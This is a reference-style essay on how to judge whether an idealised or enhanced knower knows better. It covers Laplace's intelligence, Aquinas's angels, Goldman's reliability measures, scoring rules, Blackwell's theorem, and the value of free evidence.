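# Idealised and Enhanced Knowers: What Counts as an Improvement in Knowing

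## What is compared when one agent is said to know more than another

An idealised or enhanced knower is an agent, imagined or real, that knows or could come to know more than human beings do. Medieval theologians asked how angels know things, and Newtonian astronomy inspired the idea of an intelligence that could calculate the whole future. Many philosophers now measure human reasoning against a hypothetical, perfectly rational agent, and a few have asked what would follow if genetic engineering or computing produced beings with better minds than people have. The subject belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge. Its main problem is how to tell whether a change makes an agent a better knower, and the answer depends on what one is comparing.

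### The basic terms

Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking something to be true. It need not involve doubt or deliberation. Most people believe that they have heads, for example, but hardly ever think about it (*Belief*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) gives the example of believing that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey.

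Beliefs also vary in strength. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). For example, the speaker in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* strongly believes that he is alive, is fairly confident that he will live until his next conference talk, and is less confident that the talk will go well. Bayesian epistemology studies the rules for credences, including how to change them as evidence comes in.

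An agent's evidence is what it has to reason from, such as observations, instrument readings and what other people have told it. A fingerprint that no detective has found is not yet anyone's evidence, however much it would prove if found.

Knowledge requires more than true belief, since a lucky guess can be true. Philosophers disagree about what else it requires. Treanor (2013), in *The Measure of Knowledge*, mentions justification, warrant and intellectual virtue as candidates but sets the dispute aside, because one can ask what it is to have more knowledge without settling exactly what knowledge is.

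Understanding goes beyond knowing that something is so. Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* contrasts knowing that an eclipse occurred with understanding why it occurred. It describes a view, with roots in Aristotle, that what understanding adds is knowledge of the cause. Others stress how the parts of a subject are connected. A discussion of Greek theories of knowledge in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates this emphasis on system and interconnection more with the modern idea of understanding than with that of knowledge.

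### Counting what an agent knows

An adult knows more than she did when she was ten. Treanor takes this to be obviously true and asks what makes it true. He argues against the natural answer, that she now has more pieces of knowledge. If there are infinitely many truths, she was ignorant of infinitely many at ten and still is today. Infinite sets are usually compared by pairing off their members, and by that method neither set of unknown truths is larger, so if we measured her ignorance by counting, it would not have shrunk.

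Counting truths also fails when agents know only finitely many things. Treanor imagines Smith, who travels the world and comes to know everything in a thirty-volume encyclopaedia, and Jones, equally gifted, who spends his life in a windowless room with a crude tape measure. Jones repeatedly pulls out the tape, reads the number and memorises it. He learns one truth about the tape for every truth Smith learns, yet Smith plainly knows more.

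Treanor's explanation is that Smith's picture of the world is much more like the real world than Jones's is. That is plausible, but it needs an account of likeness. We can draw a more modest conclusion without one. Each man can answer questions that the other cannot (Smith cannot say what the tape read on Jones's 18,756,391st pull), so anyone who ranks them has to treat some truths as bigger or weightier than others. Treanor thinks that truths really do differ in size. Ranking is much easier when one agent can answer everything that another can, and more. Treanor doubts that the harder cases are incomparable. It may be hard to say whether a topologist knows more about topology than a set theorist knows about set theory, but nobody hesitates to say that the set theorist knows more about set theory than a layman knows about topology.

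An agent's current knowledge also differs from what it could find out. A retired botanist knows more about mosses than a gifted ten-year-old, but the child may be able to learn everything the botanist knows and more. Most claims about superior knowers concern what they could find out.

### Idealised agents and enhanced agents

An idealised agent is an imagined agent that an author stipulates to be free of some human limits, such as finite memory or faulty logic. Hájek and Lin (2017) observe that traditional epistemology typically deals with what human beings know and believe, while the "poster child" of Bayesian epistemology is an ideally rational agent. Such an agent is often logically omniscient, meaning it knows every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it knows. Because this knowledge is stipulated, the author doesn't have to explain how the agent acquired it.

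An enhanced agent is an actual or possible agent whose senses, memory, reasoning or concepts have improved beyond its starting point, and an account of such an agent has to explain how the improvement could happen. In *Prolegomena to Any Future Philosophy*, Walker proposes the experimental hypothesis that a primate with a brain of 2,200 cubic centimetres, against roughly 1,300 in human beings, would exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed chimpanzees. He concedes that gross brain size may be the wrong thing to increase, and that other things might have to change with it, including the blood supply, the heart, the skeleton that carries the heavier head, and perhaps the length of life. We can stipulate that an idealised agent lacks one limit and is otherwise unchanged, but an actual enhancement usually requires other changes too. Studying an idealised agent therefore shows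 what would follow if a limit were absent, without showing that anyone could remove it.

The most famous idealised agent is the intelligence imagined by the French mathematician Laplace in *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a lecture of 1795. Laplace held that each state of the universe is the effect of the state before it and the cause of the next. His imagined intelligence knew, for a single instant, all the forces in nature and the situation of every being, and was vast enough to analyse these data. It could cover the largest bodies and the lightest atom in one formula. Nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it, so it would have no use for credences between 0 and 1.

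The intelligence Laplace imagines uses the same method as an astronomer, but it has more information and can calculate more. His example of human success is the comet that Halley recognised as the one seen in 1531, 1607 and 1682. Clairaut predicted the date of its next passage near the sun after "immense calculations" of the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. For Laplace, such achievements give a "feeble idea" of the vast intelligence and lead the human mind towards it, although the mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from it.

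In *Whether the higher angels understand by more universal species than the lower*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas argues that angels know things through forms in the mind, which he calls "species". The higher an angel ranks, the fewer and more general its forms. God knows everything through one thing, the divine essence. Lower minds need many forms to know the same things, and the lower the mind, the more it needs. Aquinas sees a faint parallel among human beings, some of whom can grasp a truth only if a teacher explains it in every detail, while others can grasp many things from a few.

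Aquinas distinguishes two senses of "knowing universally" to answer the objection that general knowledge seems worse than detailed knowledge. In the first sense, the agent knows only the general nature of a thing, which is a defect, since a person who knew a man only as an animal would know him badly. In the second, the agent uses one general means to know each particular thing in its own right, which is a perfection. He makes the related point in *Of The Mode Of Angelic Knowledge* that an intellect can behold many objects at the same time under a single form.

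Aquinas thought that angels exist, but a reader who disagrees can still treat them as idealised agents and usefully contrast them with Laplace's intelligence. Laplace's intelligence is superior because it can answer more questions. In this article of Aquinas, a higher angel need not know anything that a lower one does not, because its superiority lies in how it takes in the same objects. Comparing the two angels only by the answers they could give might therefore show no difference.

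### Extension and new access

Some gains in knowledge seem to add more of the same kind, while others seem to give access to a new kind. The following way of separating them is original to this reference.

An agent's architecture is the fixed organisation of its senses, memory, representations and processing. The agent's resources are whatever can increase without changing the architecture, such as time, data, storage, tools and teaching. Its reach, written R(A, r), is the set of questions it can reliably answer with architecture A and resources r.

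Suppose that a question q lies outside R(A, r), and that after some change the agent can answer it. The gain is an extension if q lies inside R(A, r′) for some larger stock of resources r′, meaning that the agent could have answered it with more resources and the same architecture. The gain is new access if no increase in resources, however large, would have been enough without a change of architecture. Gains that are not answers to questions, such as a new experience, can be classified in the same way, by asking whether more resources could have produced them in the same architecture.

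The test is what would have been enough to produce the gain, regardless of how it came about. If a surgeon gave a patient a perfect memory for telephone numbers, the patient's architecture would change, but the gain would still be an extension because an address book would have supplied the same numbers. The definition also sets no limit on growth, so an answer that a person could reach only after ten thousand years of arithmetic counts as an extension. This is a real drawback of drawing the line here, because some gains that count as extensions are impossible in practice.

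It is easy to make judgements of new access too soon. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists who visited the earth about 40,000 years ago. The visitors found brains adapted to slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, and concluded that human beings would never understand curved space-time while their biology stayed the same. Human biology has not changed significantly since then, but physicists now understand curved space-time through instruments, mathematics and the pooled work of many people. In the terms above, the visitors mistook R(A, r), for the meagre resources r they saw, for the limit of A. Their mistake shows that little can be inferred about an agent's limits from what it fails to grasp at present, though human minds may still have such a limit, which philosophers call cognitive closure.

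Walker distinguishes two kinds of scepticism. A sceptic about justification accepts that people can formulate the true hypothesis but doubts whether they can ever establish it, while a sceptic about thought doubts whether they can formulate it at all. More evidence may well provide the missing justification, but it is much less clear whether any amount of data or teaching could provide a missing thought. The difficult cases, where an agent might gain new access, tend to involve missing thoughts.

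### A colour-blind person with a spectrometer

Suppose a red tile and a green tile look exactly alike to a woman with red-green colour blindness. Her spectrometer, which measures how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength, gives different readings for the two tiles. But two surfaces can reflect different mixtures of wavelengths and still look the same to people with ordinary sight, so she also needs a table of how the receptors in an ordinary eye respond to each wavelength. With both, she can work out whether most people would see a difference in colour between any two tiles in the same light.

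So if what she gained is an answer, the gain is an extension. Her eyes and brain are unchanged, but a tool and some data let her answer questions she couldn't answer before.

Understanding is harder to classify. The woman with the spectrometer can learn why the tiles differ, from the chemistry of the pigments to the workings of the receptors, and on the causal view that Grimm describes she may end up understanding colour better than a neighbour who sees it normally. She gains this understanding by being taught, so it too is an extension. But "understanding" can also mean an immediate, intuitive grasp. Boudry and colleagues distinguish representational access, the ability to state an accurate theory of something, from imaginative understanding, an intuitive grasp of what the theory says. Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of the cube. Mathematicians can derive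 the number of its faces, edges and vertices, but perhaps cannot picture it. The woman could be in the same position with colour. She might improve with practice, as Boudry and colleagues note that experts in general relativity acquire some feel for curved space-time after years of exposure. If practice would be enough, even the intuitive grasp is an extension.

She still does not see the difference between the tiles. No number of readings will make them look different to her, though a change in her eyes or brain might, if anything could. Such a change would give her access to a new experience. Whether she also lacks knowledge of some fact is a separate question, and it is central to the dispute over what philosophers call the knowledge argument.

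Whether she can come to know the colours of the tiles therefore depends on whether knowing them means having an answer, an understanding or an experience.

### Where the agent stops

The example was straightforward because the spectrometer sat on a table, where everyone would call it a tool. Boudry and colleagues argue that whether human beings are perceptually "closed" to ultraviolet light depends on whether one counts extension devices. They make the same point about thinking, distinguishing the limits of bare brains from the limits of brains with scaffolds, by which they mean writing, mathematics, computers and other people.

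A clerk who cannot hold long sums in his head can do them in a notebook. If the notebook is a resource, his new ability is an extension. But the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers have proposed that the mind literally includes such things as notebooks and computer screens. On that view, the clerk with his notebook has a larger memory than the clerk without it, and so a different architecture. If he could never do the sums in his head, however much time he had, the same ability counts as new access.

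Teaching raises a different problem because what is taught becomes part of the student. A student who has learned calculus has representations that she lacked before. If these count as part of her architecture, every successful mathematics course gives new access, but if only the capacity to acquire them counts, the course is a resource like any other. Collaboration complicates the comparison further. Boudry and colleagues think that probably no single scientist understands all the details behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, though the scientific community does. The community may have answered a question beyond any one member's bare brain, and each member's reach then depends on whether the others count as tools.

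Where an implant sits does not determine what it does. If a colour-blind woman's spectrometer is moved from the table to under her skull, and its readings are played quietly into her ear, it does exactly what it did before. If it is instead connected to her visual system so that red and green begin to look different, her sense of sight has changed, even though the hardware may be nearly the same.

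A workable convention is to count whatever an agent uses through its existing senses, actions and powers of learning as a resource, and whatever alters those senses or powers as a change of architecture. Notebooks, teachers and the whispering implant are then resources, while the implant that changes how things look is a change of architecture. Clark and Chalmers would have grounds to object, and the convention doesn't help classify Walker's enlarged brain. Extra tissue that only stored more would in effect be a resource, but it would be a new architecture if it let its owner form concepts that no human being could form. Measuring the tissue's volume would not be enough to determine which it was.

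## Measures of epistemic improvement: accuracy, information and questions answered

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed judging a way of forming beliefs by the true and false beliefs it produces. These results are a better guide to whether someone's knowing has improved than the volume of their brain or the position of an implant. Goldman's proposal was a departure because, as Hatfield (1986) points out in *Cognition and Epistemic Reliability*, many philosophers had argued that where a belief came from has no bearing on whether it is justified.

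### Reliability, power and speed

Goldman has three measures for an individual. Thagard (1997) explains them in *Internet Epistemology* and applies them to the printing press and the early World Wide Web. Reliability is the proportion of truths among the beliefs a practice produces. Power is its ability to help people find true answers to the questions that interest them. Speed is how quickly it leads to those answers. For institutions, Goldman adds fecundity, which is the ability to bring true beliefs to many people, and efficiency, which is keeping the cost of true answers low.

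These measures can rank the same people differently. Suppose three students are asked the same 100 questions, and a student's power is the share of all 100 that they answer correctly.

| Student | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Reliability | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary | 90 | 81 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Bold | 100 | 82 | 18 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The cautious student is perfectly reliable because she believes almost nothing. The bold student answered ten more questions than the ordinary one, and got one of them right and nine wrong. To judge whether that is an improvement, we need to know how bad an error is compared with a blank.

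Fallis (2008), in *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia*, asks whether someone buying an encyclopaedia cares more about how much accurate information it contains or about how much of its information is accurate. He notes that epistemologists typically treat falling into error as the worst outcome, and cites Hume and Descartes. But if no number of truths could make up for the risk of error, the safest policy would be to believe nothing. Fallis instead thinks that Wikipedia's power, speed and fecundity arguably outweigh any deficiency in its reliability.

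Speed trades off against accuracy and power. A navigator who takes an hour to fix a ship's position may be more accurate than one who takes a minute, but the ship can run aground before the hour is up. The slower navigator has no answer by then, so when there is a deadline, being too slow also means having less power.

Power also depends on whose questions we use. A child who has ten questions and answers eight correctly has a power of 0.8. If she grows up to have a thousand questions and answers five hundred correctly, her power falls to 0.5, but we would not say she has become a worse knower. A fair comparison must use the same questions for both agents, or for the same agent before and after the change.

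An agent's reach is the set of questions it can reliably answer. It combines two of Goldman's measures by setting a minimum reliability and then measuring power. Alston reports in *Goldman on Epistemic Justification* that Goldman considered two kinds of minimum standard for justified belief: a resource-relative one, which depends on how well human beings can do, and a resource-independent one, which is fixed regardless of human capacities. Goldman tentatively preferred a fixed level, with more than half of the beliefs a process produces being true. Alston objects to a single minimum for every process, because nobody expects memories of early childhood, or judgements about other people's motives, to be right as often as judgements about objects directly in front of us.

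A standard that changes with the agent causes trouble when we compare agents with different powers, though Alston has a point about ordinary praise and blame. If we required each agent to use the most reliable process available to it, a person whose eyesight improved would face a stricter test than before, and some of her old ways of looking would now fail it even though she had lost no truths.

Alston concludes that the reliability of a process has to be what it would do over a long and varied range of cases, not its actual track record, because a bad process used only once may happen to give a true belief. Hatfield doubts that even this is always well defined. One of Goldman's examples of a basic mental process is a spontaneous search of memory for information that fits a new belief. Hatfield observes that this search promotes truth if the stored beliefs are mostly true and error if they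 are mostly false. The process has no reliability of its own. An enhancement that made the search faster and more thorough could therefore improve a well-informed person and make a badly misinformed one worse.

### Scoring degrees of belief

Goldman's ratios treat a belief as something an agent either has or lacks. A forecaster who thought rain barely more likely than not, and another who was nearly certain of it, would get the same credit for a wet day. To compare credences we need a scoring rule, a formula that measures how far credences lie from the truth. Let c be the agent's credence in a proposition, and let v be 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Two rules are in common use:

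- Brier penalty: (v − c)²
- Logarithmic penalty: −ln c if the proposition is true, and −ln(1 − c) if it is false

Lower penalties are better, and for several propositions one usually takes the mean.

The Brier score squares the distance between a credence and the truth because, with the plain distance, people could expect to do better by misreporting their credences. Suppose a woman's credence in rain is 0.7. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if she reports 0.7, and 0.3 × 1² = 0.30 if she pretends to be certain of rain, so she expects to do better by reporting her real credence. With the plain distance, she should expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for pretending to be certain. A scoring rule is called proper if agents can never expect to do better by departing from their own credences. The Brier and logarithmic rules are both proper.

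They still disagree about who is more accurate. Take two propositions, both of them true, and two agents:

| Agent | Credence in first truth | Credence in second truth | Mean Brier penalty | Mean logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.423 | 1.05 |
| Y | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.414 | 1.21 |

Y is slightly better by the Brier rule and clearly worse by the logarithmic rule, because the two rules penalise bad mistakes differently. No Brier penalty can exceed 1, so Y's credence of 0.09 in a truth already puts the penalty near the maximum. If that credence dropped to 0.009, Y's Brier penalty on the proposition would rise only from 0.83 to 0.98. The logarithmic penalty would rise from 2.4 to 4.7, and it grows without limit as the credence approaches 0.

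If each agent treats the two true propositions as independent, the agent with the higher credence that both are true always has the lower total logarithmic penalty. X's credence that both are true is 0.35 × 0.35, or about 0.12, and Y's is 0.99 × 0.09, or about 0.09, so X has the lower penalty. Someone who cares about getting the whole picture right therefore has a reason to use the logarithmic rule, but there is a reason to prefer Brier's for someone who cares about the two questions separately and doesn't think that being almost certain of a falsehood is enormously worse than being fairly confident of it.

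We can turn these credences back into plain beliefs by counting an agent as believing anything to which it gives a credence of at least 0.9. Y then has one true belief, the first truth, and one false belief, the negation of the second, to which it gives 0.91. X believes nothing, so its power is zero and its reliability is zero divided by zero. We can learn almost nothing about X from Goldman's measures, although X's caution is what earns it the better logarithmic score.

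The means above also give both propositions equal weight. Treanor's traveller and his man with the tape measure showed that some truths seem to matter more than others, and here the weights can matter more than the choice of rule. If the first proposition carries more than about 57 per cent of the weight, Y does better on both rules. If it carries less than about 49 per cent, X does better on both. The rules disagree only in the narrow band between. (Neither rule is a measure of distance from ideal coherence. An agent can have perfectly consistent credences and still be far from the truth.)

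One objection of principle to averaging is that it lets a gain on one proposition offset a loss on another. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, argues against deriving what people ought to believe from the value of states such as having true beliefs. In ethics, he says, putting the good before the right often leads people to approve implausible trade-offs, and he thinks the same happens in epistemology. Suppose that by believing one thing against the evidence I could acquire a hundred true beliefs about other things. The total would go up, but that would hardly make the first belief reasonable. This seems to me a good reason not to use a mean score as a rule for forming beliefs. It is a weaker objection to using one to compare two agents after the fact, since we can say that Y ended up more accurate overall without saying that Y was justified in being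 so sure of a falsehood.

### Comparing sources of information

A score depends partly on luck, and nobody can compute one without knowing the truth. To choose between two instruments before using them, we need another way to compare them. The statistician David Blackwell supplied one in the early 1950s.

Blackwell calls any source of information an "experiment". QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* describes an experiment as a table giving the probability of each result in each possible state of the world. A garbling adds random noise to the source by replacing each result with another according to fixed probabilities. These depend only on the result, not on the state of the world, so the noise adds no information about that state. Blackwell's theorem is that one source is at least as useful as another for every decision exactly when the second is a garbling of the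 first.

One half of the theorem is easy to see. If the second source is a garbling of the first, then anyone who has the first can add the noise herself and act on the result, so she can always do at least as well as someone who has only the second. The converse, which is harder to show, is that if the second source is not a garbling of the first, the second is more useful for some decision.

Suppose a test for water under a field is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is water. Flipping a quarter of its results at random produces a garbled test, which is right when the original was right and its result was not flipped, or when the original was wrong and its result was flipped. Its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. A 70% test is therefore a garbling of a 90% test, and nobody with a free choice between them has a reason to prefer it. The 70% test can still do better on a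 particular day, because in 2.5% of cases the flip turns a wrong result into a right one.

Blackwell's order is closely connected to scoring rules. Pruss (2025) explains that one experiment has at least as good an expected score as another on every proper scoring rule exactly when convex domination holds between the credences the two are likely to produce. He traces this comparison to Blackwell's 1953 paper. Roughly, the better experiment spreads the agent's credences further towards 0 and 1. Someone who starts at 0.5 moves to 0.9 or 0.1 after the 90% test, but only to 0.7 or 0.3 after the 70% test. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.09 with the 90% test and 0.21 with the 70% test, and her expected logarithmic penalties are 0.33 and 0.61. Although the Brier and logarithmic rules could rank X and Y differently, they always rank two sources the same way by expected benefit when one garbles the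 other.

Blackwell's order is partial, meaning that it leaves many pairs of sources unranked, because neither source is a garbling of the other. Suppose a machine has exactly one faulty part, which may be the pump, the motor or the valve. A pump test lights up if and only if the pump is faulty, and a valve test lights up if and only if the valve is. The pump test gives the same result for a faulty motor as for a faulty valve, so no garbling of it can distinguish the two. The valve test does distinguish them, so it is not a garbling of the pump test. By the same reasoning, the pump test is not a garbling of the valve test, because it distinguishes a faulty pump from a faulty motor. Which test a mechanic would want depends on whether they have a spare pump or a spare valve.

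Two tests can be incomparable even when there are only two possible states, if their errors are lopsided. Suppose one medical test never raises a false alarm but misses half of all cases, while another catches every case but raises a false alarm for half of healthy people. A positive result on the first proves illness, a negative result on the second proves health, and adding noise to either test cannot turn it into the other.

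The two examples also differ in what more data can do. The majority result of nine independent runs of the 70% water test is right about 90% of the time, so an agent could get the benefit of the better test by repeating the worse one. That gain is an extension. The mechanic can't distinguish a faulty motor from a faulty valve however often he repeats the pump test. He needs a different instrument, and whether that gain is also an extension depends on whether he can use the instrument with the senses he already has.

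Blackwell's order ranks sources of information and assumes that their users draw every conclusion the results support. Two agents with the same source therefore rank equally, even if one reasons better. The order also fixes the list of possible states in advance, so it cannot measure what someone gains by learning the concept of a valve for the first time.

### When free evidence helps, and when it does harm

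The best-known argument that more evidence is better is I. J. Good's, from 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes it as a proof within L. J. Savage's decision theory that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Torsell finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

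The argument compares two policies. An agent can choose now, taking whichever act has the highest expected value on its present credences. Or it can look at the evidence first, update its credences, and then choose. In symbols, with P for credence, u for value, a for acts, s for states and e for possible pieces of evidence:

- Choosing now: maxₐ Σₛ P(s) u(a, s)
- Looking first: Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) u(a, s)

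Looking at the evidence before acting never has lower value than acting without looking. An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each possible piece of evidence, which is at least as good as picking one act for all of them, because the agent could still ignore the evidence. If some possible evidence would make a different act strictly better, looking first has higher value.

Suppose a farmer has a credence of 0.5 that there is water under her field. A well is worth 10 to her if she strikes water and costs her 12 if she doesn't. Digging now has an expected value of −1, so she doesn't dig and gets 0. With the 90% test, she would dig only after a positive result, when the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 12 = 7.8. She expects a positive result half the time, so free access to the test is worth 3.9. The 70% test is worth 1.7, which is less, as Blackwell's theorem requires.

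Good's result concerns expected value, so the farmer can still be unlucky. There is a 5% chance that the 90% test will lead her to dig a dry well she would not otherwise have dug. The expected value also depends on her own credences, so if those were foolish to begin with, the theorem guarantees only that looking is a good idea according to them.

The result also assumes that gathering the evidence takes no time or money and does not change the outcomes themselves. The agent must choose by expected value and update by conditionalisation, which means that its new credences are its old ones conditional on what it has learned. Good and Savage had the agent learn its evidence for certain, but Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of a cloth in bad light, provided that the agent updates by a rule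 due to Richard Jeffrey.

The assumption that causes the most trouble is that the agent can tell what evidence it has. Geanakoplos (2021) gives a case with three states in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*. We can picture the states as a needle pointing left, to the middle or right, with the agent's credences being 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. The agent can take a bet that pays 1 if the needle is in the middle and loses 1 otherwise. Without looking, it expects −1/7 from the bet, so it declines and gets 0.

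Suppose the agent now looks at the needle. If the needle is in the middle, the agent sees that it is and takes the bet. If the needle points left, the agent sees only that it does not point right. Its credences are then 2/5 in left and 3/5 in middle, so the bet looks worth 1/5 and the agent takes it. The same happens, with left and right swapped, if the needle points right. The agent now bets in every state, and its expected payoff has dropped from 0 to −1/7, even though it never ruled out the truth and always did what seemed best given its evidence.

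The agent missed the significance of its own lack of certainty. If the needle had been in the middle, the agent would have been certain of it. A Bayesian who understood the set-up would notice the lack of certainty, infer that the needle was on the left or the right, and decline. Geanakoplos compares this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which the clue is that a dog did nothing in the night-time. He thinks most people are closer to Dr Watson than to Holmes at noticing such clues.

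Mistakes of this kind are not always costly, and Geanakoplos works out exactly when they can be. He shows that additional information never lowers the expected payoff if the agent meets three conditions:

- It never rules out the true state.
- Whatever it knows, it would also know in every state that it considers possible.
- Any two of the sets of possibilities that it might be left with either have nothing in common or lie one inside the other.

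If any of these conditions fails, there is some decision in which the additional information does harm. The agent with the needle breaks the third condition, because "left or middle" and "middle or right" overlap without either containing the other. A gambler who notices when his horse is winning but ignores the news when it is losing also processes information improperly, yet he meets all three conditions. If the horse has an even chance of winning, and a bet pays 1 if it wins and loses 2 if it doesn't, he bets only when the news is good and can expect to gain 1/2.

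Kevin Dorst, in *Evidence: A Guide for the Uncertain* (2020), thinks that even a rational person may be unsure what her evidence supports, though one could instead treat the needle case as a simple blunder that any properly rational agent would avoid. He proposes a principle, Trust, for when evidence is worth using despite this uncertainty. Roughly, if you learn that the evidence warrants at least a certain confidence in something, you should become at least that confident. Dorst argues that Trust is both necessary and sufficient for always preferring to use free evidence. The needle case violates it. Wherever the needle points, the evidence warrants a confidence of at least 3/5 that it is in the middle. Learning this gives the agent no new information, so the agent's confidence should stay at 3/7.

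Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* raises two problems for the advice to gather free evidence before deciding. The advice fails on some views of evidence and some non-standard decision theories, and it isn't general enough, because it recommends free evidence over no evidence but doesn't recommend more informative free evidence over less. Ye defends a comparative principle to replace it. Blackwell's theorem already solves the second problem for ideal Bayesians. For other agents, the needle example shows that gaining a new sense can leave them worse off if they don't understand what the absence of a signal from it means.

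### Truth, knowledge or understanding

All of these measures concern truth and the better decisions that come from having credences closer to it. Many philosophers think truth is not enough. Fallis traces the question of why knowledge is more valuable than mere true belief back to Plato, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* lists stability among the topics in the modern debate. For example, someone who knows the road is less likely than someone who guessed right to abandon her belief at the first unexpected bend.

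In *The Epistemology of Cognitive Enhancement*, Carter and Pritchard apply the dispute to enhanced minds. They describe a man called Chip who, without knowing it, has a computer chip in his brain. Whenever he considers which way he is facing, he forms a correct belief but has no idea why. Chip* has an equally reliable implant, but it is better integrated with the rest of his mind, so his beliefs about direction fit with his understanding of how he comes by them. Carter and Pritchard think Chip* is clearly more enhanced. An account on which enhancement aims only at true belief cannot explain this difference, because both men have gained the same true beliefs about direction. An account on which enhancement aims at knowledge can explain it, because most philosophers deny that reliability like Chip's is enough for knowledge.

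A defender of true belief can reply that if Chip* understands where his beliefs come from, he presumably has some true beliefs that Chip lacks, such as beliefs about his own reliability, and those count too. He may also be quicker to notice when the implant goes wrong. The example works best if the integration adds no true beliefs, but then it is less obvious that Chip* is better off.

Carter and Pritchard argue that knowledge is also the wrong goal, because a person can have knowledge without understanding. A fire officer may tell an eight-year-old that his school burned down because of faulty wiring. The child then knows the cause, but if he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, he doesn't understand why the school burned down.

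Cases of understanding without knowledge are harder to find. In Carter and Pritchard's example, Ethan comes home to a burning house and asks someone in uniform about the cause. She is a real fire officer who knows that the cause was faulty wiring, and she tells him so. Everyone else nearby in the same uniform is on the way to a fancy-dress party, and if Ethan had asked one of them, he would have formed a false belief. Carter and Pritchard deny that he knows the cause, since he could so easily have been wrong. They still think he understands why his house burned down, because he got the explanation from someone who knew and he grasps how faulty wiring can start a fire. They contrast him with Alexander, who asks a partygoer, gets an invented answer that happens to be true, and has neither knowledge nor understanding.

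The weak point is the claim that Ethan doesn't know. He asked an expert and she told him the truth, and many would say that the partygoers he never spoke to make no difference. On that view he has both knowledge and understanding, so the example doesn't count against the causal account that Grimm describes, on which understanding is knowledge of causes. Carter and Pritchard propose that enhancement should aim at cognitive achievement, which makes the agent's part in the success matter.

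A parallel dispute concerns scientific progress. Alexander Bird, in *What Is Scientific Progress?* (2007), holds that science progresses when scientific knowledge accumulates. He imagines a community that uses a hopeless method, such as astrology, and by a fluke keeps arriving at true beliefs. Bird denies that this is progress. If the community later discovers that its method is worthless and gives up the beliefs, a simple count of truths would show a decline. That seems wrong, because giving up the beliefs was a sensible response to the discovery.

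Finnur Dellsén, in *Scientific Progress: Knowledge versus Understanding* (2016), replies that progress consists in grasping how to correctly explain or predict more of the world. One of his examples is Einstein's 1905 explanation of Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a liquid, by the impact of molecules. Einstein arguably had too little evidence to know that he was right, but his paper seems to have advanced physics. Bird's defenders can say that the advance came a few years later, when Jean Perrin's experiments supported the explanation, but this has the awkward implication that Einstein's paper only prepared for progress.

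Some of this disagreement is about which questions to ask an agent, and in what circumstances. The eight-year-old can say what caused the fire, but not whether new wiring would have prevented it. If we include such questions, part of what people call understanding counts as power. Ethan can answer everything that a luckier neighbour can, and the difference between them appears only when we ask how each would have fared with another informant, which is a matter of reliability across nearby cases. The intuitive grasp that Boudry and colleagues call imaginative understanding is harder to capture this way, since two mathematicians could give identical answers about a tesseract even if only one of them could picture it.

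## Idealised knowers and how real agents can approach them

Good's case for free evidence and Blackwell's ranking of sources both assume an agent that draws every conclusion its evidence supports. No such agent exists, but many philosophers study what one would believe, and their field is known as ideal epistemology. Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, lists the usual stipulations, which include these:

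- The agent is logically omniscient.
- Its credences are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. It gives every logical truth a credence of 1, for example, and its credences in "rain" and "no rain" add up to 1.
- It updates by conditionalisation, instantly, and forgets none of its evidence.

Some authors also give the idealised knower perfect self-knowledge. *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* (Thorstad, 2023) cites Ralph Wedgwood's picture of an angel inside the thinker's head who knows every fact about the thinker's mental states and does any calculation the thinker needs.

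An ideally rational agent still has limited evidence. Christensen (2007) explains in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* that rationality is a matter of reacting correctly to the evidence one has, so an ideally rational detective can accuse the wrong man if the clues point to him. Laplace's intelligence is a much stronger ideal because it also has complete data.

Richard Foley thought it arbitrary to count ignorance of logic, but not ignorance of the facts, against an agent's rationality, since knowing all the facts is as much an ideal as knowing all of logic. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, answers with the example of a deceiving demon. A demon that makes the world look very different from how it is leaves its victim misinformed but possibly still rational, whereas one that makes contradictions seem true damages the victim's rationality. The contrast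 is convincing for gross errors, but much more argument is needed to show that a rational agent would be certain of a theorem whose proof runs to a thousand pages. Smithies makes that claim only about ideal rationality and accepts that ordinary standards are more relaxed.

### Why logical omniscience is hard to remove from a model

The standard way of modelling knowledge makes every agent logically omniscient, even if the modeller doesn't want it to. This approach descends from work by the logician Jaakko Hintikka in the 1960s. A possible world is a complete and consistent description of a way things might be. An agent knows a sentence if it is true in every world the agent has not ruled out, and the agent learns by ruling out more worlds. Someone who learns that Canberra is the capital of Australia rules out the worlds where it is not.

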